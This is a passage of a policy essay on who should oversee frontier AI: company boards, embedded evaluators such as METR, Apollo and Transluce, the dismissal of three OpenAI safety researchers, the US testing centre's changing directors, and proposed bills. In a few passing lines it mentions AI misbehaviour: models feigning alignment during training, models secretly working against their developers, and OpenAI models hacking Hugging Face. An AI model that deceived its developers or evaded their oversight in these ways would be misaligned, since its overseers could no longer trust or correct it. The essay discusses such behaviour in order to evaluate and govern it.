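Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people with the relevant technical knowledge. Most researchers who have worked on frontier models own shares in a developer or did until recently. Within ten years, Christiano has worked at OpenAI, served as a trustee of Anthropic, evaluated models for the US government and joined OpenAI's board. He is still a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre, but his OpenAI board seat requires him to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. A strict test might exclude him, and few other people have similar experience.

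A regulator that knew little about AI would have to judge candidates by their job titles and reputations. Even so, having to explain to an official why a candidate is suitable might discourage a company from filling its board with the chief executive's friends.

### Assessors inside the company

A board that lacks technical knowledge could instead rely on outside experts. In 2026 the leading American companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

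Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model pretends during training to share its developers' aims. The stated purpose is to close the gap between what the company knows about its models and what outsiders know. A board's outside directors also know less about the models than the company does.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models in different ways. Before that it had published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The terms of the four agreements differ:

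- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Apollo is sending six people for four months to look into whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains.
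- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get the same access as employees, but Transluce says it isn't getting that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has broken the pledge, but praises its choice of assessors and notes that it let them in voluntarily.

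Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This is one of the less noticed terms, but it may matter most to a board, because the directors will get an account of the company's tests that hasn't passed through its executives. Toner says she lacked such an account in 2023, and HBOS's board might have benefited from something similar.

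Assessors can't replace knowledgeable directors, however, because somebody on the board has to read a long report and realise that the important sentence is the one about access the company refused. Kolter and Christiano can do that, while a board of retired executives would probably ask for a summary, perhaps from the company's own safety team. Assessments may also finish too late to inform a release, since Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and OpenAI released Astra within days of rating it critical.

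The four assessors are also less independent of one another than they appear. They come from the same small field as the companies' safety teams and will examine data the company has agreed to show them. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Some of those examiners came to think like bankers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should reduce one form of the problem, but they can't stop assessors from growing fond of colleagues they see every day.

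### Three dismissals in October 2026

Assessors depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) explains that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

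OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct in which the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the details.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from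 material before sharing it.

Both accounts could be partly true. Outside assessors can work inside a company only if staff keep its secrets, and a company that ignored leaks would soon have a reason to shut the assessors out. But employees don't know which account is right when they next see something worrying. If they believe people lose their jobs for speaking freely to METR, they will be more careful about what they say, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were already becoming more careful, though the researchers had just lost their own jobs and weren't well placed to measure this.

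The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee and to two other bodies that advise on safety and on the company's mission, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The warning reached the top, but only after the researchers had lost their jobs. Paul Moore's warning at HBOS also reached the top, and the bank asked its own accountants to investigate. OpenAI's committee could do better because it is independent of the executives and two of its members could judge whether Korbak told METR anything that METR didn't need to know.

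The rest of the inquiry would be an ordinary employment investigation into who gave Wang access to the email account, when she asked the IT department to remove it, and whether OpenAI treated other staff who made similar mistakes the same way. A lawyer like Seligman is better equipped than Kolter or Christiano to find that out.

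## Who should run an AI safety agency?

Politicians choose the heads of public AI agencies and can also dismiss them, cut an agency's budget or stop it publishing, so a director's training matters only as far as the job lets them use it. Since 2024, a lawyer, a science administrator and an engineer have each run the US government's testing centre, and only the lawyer stayed for a year.

### The American centre's directors

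Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, trained as a lawyer. She dealt with the companies and the White House while Paul Christiano ran the tests of advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, and by the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had published results for one model from each company. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic.

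In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the centre's name. The following April his department picked Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre, but he lost the job within days. Accounts differ on how. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports from unnamed sources that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department chose someone else. According to a Washington Post story relayed by MeriTalk, Burns already had the post, and officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

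At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk, though the National Security Agency was reportedly using one of Anthropic's models anyway. It was also reasonable to object that Burns would have been testing the products of a company he had just left. The usual remedy is to keep a new official out of a former employer's cases for a year or two, but that is awkward in an office that tests only a handful of companies, where one of them may be a quarter of the work.

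His replacement, Chris Fall, was a fairly typical senior science administrator who had earlier managed research for the Navy and worked in the White House science office. He resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department had introduced Fall in April as "the next Director". Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that Fall gave no reason for resigning, and that people thought the centre had lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI.

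The department said in July that it would name a permanent director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been head of NIST for three weeks, took over in the meantime, and in November he was still doing both jobs. By then the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously for ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

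### What a director could do with $10 million

If a tester costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, the centre's $10 million would pay for 33 testers and leave almost nothing for computing. An expert director would probably choose better tests for them to run, and could tell which companies' claims were worth checking. But testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception requires different specialists, and several companies release new models every few months.

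Even so, expertise would have been useful in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that after the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules for doing so. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, and released it more widely only after tests and talks with the Commerce Department. Officials there had to decide whether the models were safe enough, and a director who understood the tests could have told them what the results meant.

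How much a director's skill matters depends on how often other officials act on the agency's warnings. Suppose a very good director spots four in five dangerous models and a poor one spots two in five, but officials act on only one warning in five. The good director then prevents 16% of dangerous releases and the poor one 8%. If officials acted on three warnings in five, even the poor director would prevent 24%. The share of warnings they act on depends mostly on where the agency sits in the government and whether it can publish its findings.

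The centre has stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. When an agency publishes its results, outside researchers can find mistakes in them, and a minister who ignores a warning may have to explain the decision later. Without publication, the director reports only to people who could dismiss him or her. A director who has watched two predecessors leave within four months may word bad news cautiously.

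The White House has a second source of advice in its task force on superintelligence, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. With his knowledge of auditors and access to the president, Clayton has probably influenced AI companies more this autumn than the testing centre has.

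### Scientists beneath officials in Britain and the EU

Britain's institute has always had officials at the top and scientists beneath them. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded him, followed by Henry de Zoete, who came from politics and start-ups. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher, became chief scientist. The institute has worked under three prime ministers, which is some evidence that the arrangement is durable, though British ministers have also given it far more money than the American centre gets.

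Petropoulos and Reddel, two researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, held Britain up as an example to the European Commission in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Within three months of its founding, they wrote, Britain's AI safety body had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. After more than 100 days, the EU AI Office still had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Commission was looking for the adviser among its own staff, and Petropoulos and Reddel thought it very unlikely to find a highly qualified AI scientist there. They also thought the office would struggle to recruit scientists without a well-qualified one near the top.

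Their argument resembles Goodall's claim that experts attract other experts, and it is plausible. But the British recruits joined an organisation with a civil servant as director. They seem to have come for a mission they believed in and a few well-known colleagues, such as Irving. This supports Petropoulos and Reddel's argument about the adviser, the person they were writing about, and suggests that the head of the office needn't be a scientist. Years spent at frontier developers are also an odd measure of success for a body that has to check those companies, because they reflect people's ties to the industry as well as their skill.

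A lack of scientists could hurt the EU more than Britain, because the EU office can demand information from companies, and a company can answer a vague question vaguely and truthfully. Somebody in the office has to know that a test report should state how many attempts the testers made and what tools the model had. Lucilla Sioli was still leading the office in 2025, so the EU had continuity at the top that Washington lacked.

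Petropoulos and Reddel also doubted that one organisation should both regulate AI and promote it, as the office does. America's offshore drilling regulator had a similar conflict. The choice of a head can't fix this, because a scientist and an official would face the same pressure to go easy on a European company that the Commission hoped would succeed.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis would rather put the testing in a new organisation outside the ordinary civil service. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers fund and that polices them under the SEC's supervision. Hassabis wants the new organisation's board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should be in the majority, and that government and industry should have seats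 too. He wants AI companies to provide most of the money, because good testers and the computing they need are expensive.

At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on subjects such as biological weapons, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the companies if the situation looked serious enough.

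This would deal with several of the American centre's problems. The body could pay salaries closer to the industry's, and a change of president would matter less. Hassabis describes the board in some detail but not the chief executive, who would run the tests from day to day. A board of eminent scientists might choose another scientist or, as FINRA did in 2016, a lawyer who had been a senior SEC official.

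Many of the people the body would oversee liked the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. In July, the White House was considering a similar plan that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop. Dario Amodei prefers a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

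Critics mostly doubt that the body would be independent, and they can point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has long accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it, and its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year after it gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk ones, though at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in investment disputes, so it has some interest in FINRA looking lax, but anyone can check whether FINRA used the label.

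Nguyen and colleagues compare the funding plan with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. They would still let industry money pay for shared testing equipment and software, but money from elsewhere would pay for deciding what counts as safe. Evaluators with a record of working in the public interest would do the tests. They also want companies to commit their money and access to their models in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company that dislikes a result can't quietly withdraw either one.

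A majority of independent members protects a board less than it seems to. On a nine-member board with five independent members, the majority disappears if one of the five starts advising an AI company. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but people still worry that the public governors' interests shift over time, which Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift".

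A scientific prize does not show that an expert is independent, either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton spent a decade at Google and now warns about AI catastrophe. Bengio runs a non-profit safety laboratory and has criticised Hassabis's plan for not specifying exactly when voluntary testing would become compulsory. LeCun thinks the danger is much exaggerated and has started an AI company. A president could appoint a lenient board or a strict one made up entirely of distinguished experts.

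This is a good reason to have members who aren't AI experts. The board would decide how much danger is acceptable, and a person who might lose a job to AI, or a public health official who would have to handle an outbreak, has as good a claim to a say in that as a computer scientist. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. They argue that people won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs and privacy. Seats for allies would also give some voice to people who can't vote in American elections.

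But public members who can't follow a test report will end up voting with whichever technical member they like best. They would need a few analysts of their own, paid with money that neither the companies nor the body's chief executive controls.

### What Congress would require of the head

Putting the centre into law could make the director's job more secure. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put it into law, but the draft of 16 June sets no term of office and gives the director no protection against dismissal. The commerce secretary would appoint the director and would have to ensure that he or she "has the experience and is qualified to provide advice and leadership". The draft names no field and no minimum number of years, while the laws on the heads of FEMA and the FAA are much more specific. Kelly, Burns, Fall and Raman would all have qualified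 under the draft if the secretary said so.

Other parts of the draft would make more difference than the clause on qualifications. The director could publish evaluations at his or her discretion and send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The centre would get $20 million a year. It could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's official salary of roughly $290,000. That is still modest, given that Petropoulos and Reddel estimated that a suitable candidate for the EU adviser's job could earn a six- or seven-figure sum at a leading AI company.

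The draft has gaps too. The director couldn't release information from a company without that company's consent, testing would stay voluntary, and the arrangement would expire after five years. The committee approved the bill in late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills committees passed over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

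In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more ambitious bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, receive reports of serious incidents and license the private organisations that check the largest developers. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, which requires the commerce secretary to fill it. The bill sets no qualifications or term. The department's other under secretaries need the Senate's approval, so this one would take office with less scrutiny than they do.

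The bill is much stricter about the people the Under Secretary would supervise. Checking organisations would have to disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and submit their staff's technical qualifications. Auditors would need experience of employing experts in the safety of frontier models. But the bill would allow a former AI company lobbyist with no technical experience to become the Under Secretary, who would grant the licences.

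The bill would also have the Under Secretary decide whether a model's safeguards are acceptable, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This decision is a value judgement rather than a technical one, so it supports requiring Senate confirmation more than requiring a doctorate.

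The bill's funding also shrank between drafts. An earlier version would have put the testing centre in charge and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The version introduced in July left the centre out.

Three newer proposals were under consideration in early December. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest. The table compares the three with the earlier bills.

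| Bill | Who would test or check models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, June draft | The government's centre, if companies agree | Advise and publish, but not regulate |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Private organisations with a government licence | Set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent private organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding safety standards |
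| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent private organisations | Refuse permission to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government testers inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit the growth of capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues compare the regulators' powers, not who would lead them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also covers powers but not leadership. Don Beyer, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording, so there was time to settle the question of leadership before the bill reached a vote.

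The right qualifications depend on which of these bills passes. Under the MONITOR Act, the head would license private checkers, which is much like overseeing accountants, and would mainly need to know how auditors fail. Under the SAFE AI Act, the centre's own staff would work inside the companies and could require limits on the inputs to a model's development. The head would need to understand fairly well how companies build models to know which limits would have any effect. But the commerce secretary would have the power to block a release, so the expert would still be advising a politician.

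Congress could copy the FEMA rule and require knowledge of AI evaluation and at least five years as an executive. None of the four people who led the American centre, or nearly did, would clearly have passed. Burns had the technical knowledge but not the years in management, while Fall and Raman had managed for years without working on AI evaluation. Kelly had a background in neither. Japan's Akiko Murakami might have passed, but very few other people in the world would. The rule would be easier to meet if it also accepted experience managing safety in a hazardous industry.

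### Four ways to design the post

Appointing an AI expert as head is the simplest option, and the case for it is strongest where the tests are immature and the agency is small. A director of 33 people is close enough to the work to benefit from understanding it, like the research supervisors in the older studies of scientists. But nearly anyone with the right knowledge has recently worked for an AI company, as Burns had. An expert head would also have to spend much of the week on budgets and hearings, which evidence from Chile's hospitals suggests is a poor use of someone without management training.

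A generalist head with a strong chief scientist is roughly the arrangement Britain has, America had in 2024, and NASA had under James Webb. It fits the evidence from state budget offices, where a professional staff mattered more than who chose the director. Its weakness is that the chief scientist can fail to pass on bad news, as Webb's subordinates did, or the director can ignore it.

If staff could publish their dissents, a director would find it harder to ignore bad news. America's Food and Drug Administration came close to this in 2016, when Janet Woodcock, the doctor who ran its drug centre, overruled the agency's reviewers and approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, appealed to the head of the agency, who backed Woodcock, and the agency published the arguments on both sides. Outsiders could then judge the evidence for themselves, and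 at least one large insurer refused to pay for the drug. Woodcock was an expert too, so a right of dissent is useful whether an expert or a manager is in charge.

An AI agency's chief scientist should be able to disagree publicly about facts, such as whether a test was good enough to rule out a danger, but not about how much danger to accept. Findings too useful to attackers to publish could go in secret to a committee of Congress or Parliament. The House draft's ban on releasing company information without consent would need an exception, or a company could silence the chief scientist by refusing. Directors might also appoint agreeable scientists to avoid embarrassment, so someone else should have a say in the appointment.

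Several commissioners with different backgrounds would be harder for industry to capture than one director. They might also make better judgements. If three members are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, about as good as a single expert who is right 85% of the time. But if all three rely on the same company's test results, the vote will be little better than one member's opinion. A commission that balances political parties and includes both engineers and safety managers should do better than one made up of three professors from the same field.

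Commissions are slow, though, and can become unable to act. The Federal Election Commission lacked enough members to make most decisions for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, because politicians had left seats empty. An AI agency may have only a few days to decide whether to block a release. A commission could set standards and the acceptable level of risk in advance, and leave urgent decisions to a director who reports to it. This would suit Hassabis's plan, which already includes a board but no description of who would run the agency.

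Any of these arrangements could include a fixed term for the agency's head and limits on later industry jobs. American programmes tended to score higher under chiefs with fixed terms, and insurance commissioners were stricter in states that restricted their later moves into the industry. In the capture model, limits on later jobs are most valuable when applied to industry insiders, the experts an AI agency would otherwise have most reason to distrust.

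Such limits could drive away good candidates, because a researcher loses a great deal by sitting out for two years in a field that changes every few months. To reduce that loss, the agency could pay departing directors for those two years. At $290,000 a year, that comes to $580,000. Spread over a five-year term, it is $116,000 a year, a little over 1% of the American centre's present budget. The pay wouldn't match what an AI company would offer, but it would let the former director teach, write or advise other governments.

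In the United States, a fixed term doesn't necessarily protect an agency's director from dismissal. Congress gave the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a five-year term and allowed the president to remove that person only for serious failings. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that restriction, so the president can dismiss the head at will. Since 2025 the court has also let President Trump dismiss members of several commissions. The 2020 ruling left more room for protecting lower officials who have narrow duties and don't make policy. A chief scientist who only runs tests and reports the results might fit that description, so Congress may find it easier to protect the scientist than the director.
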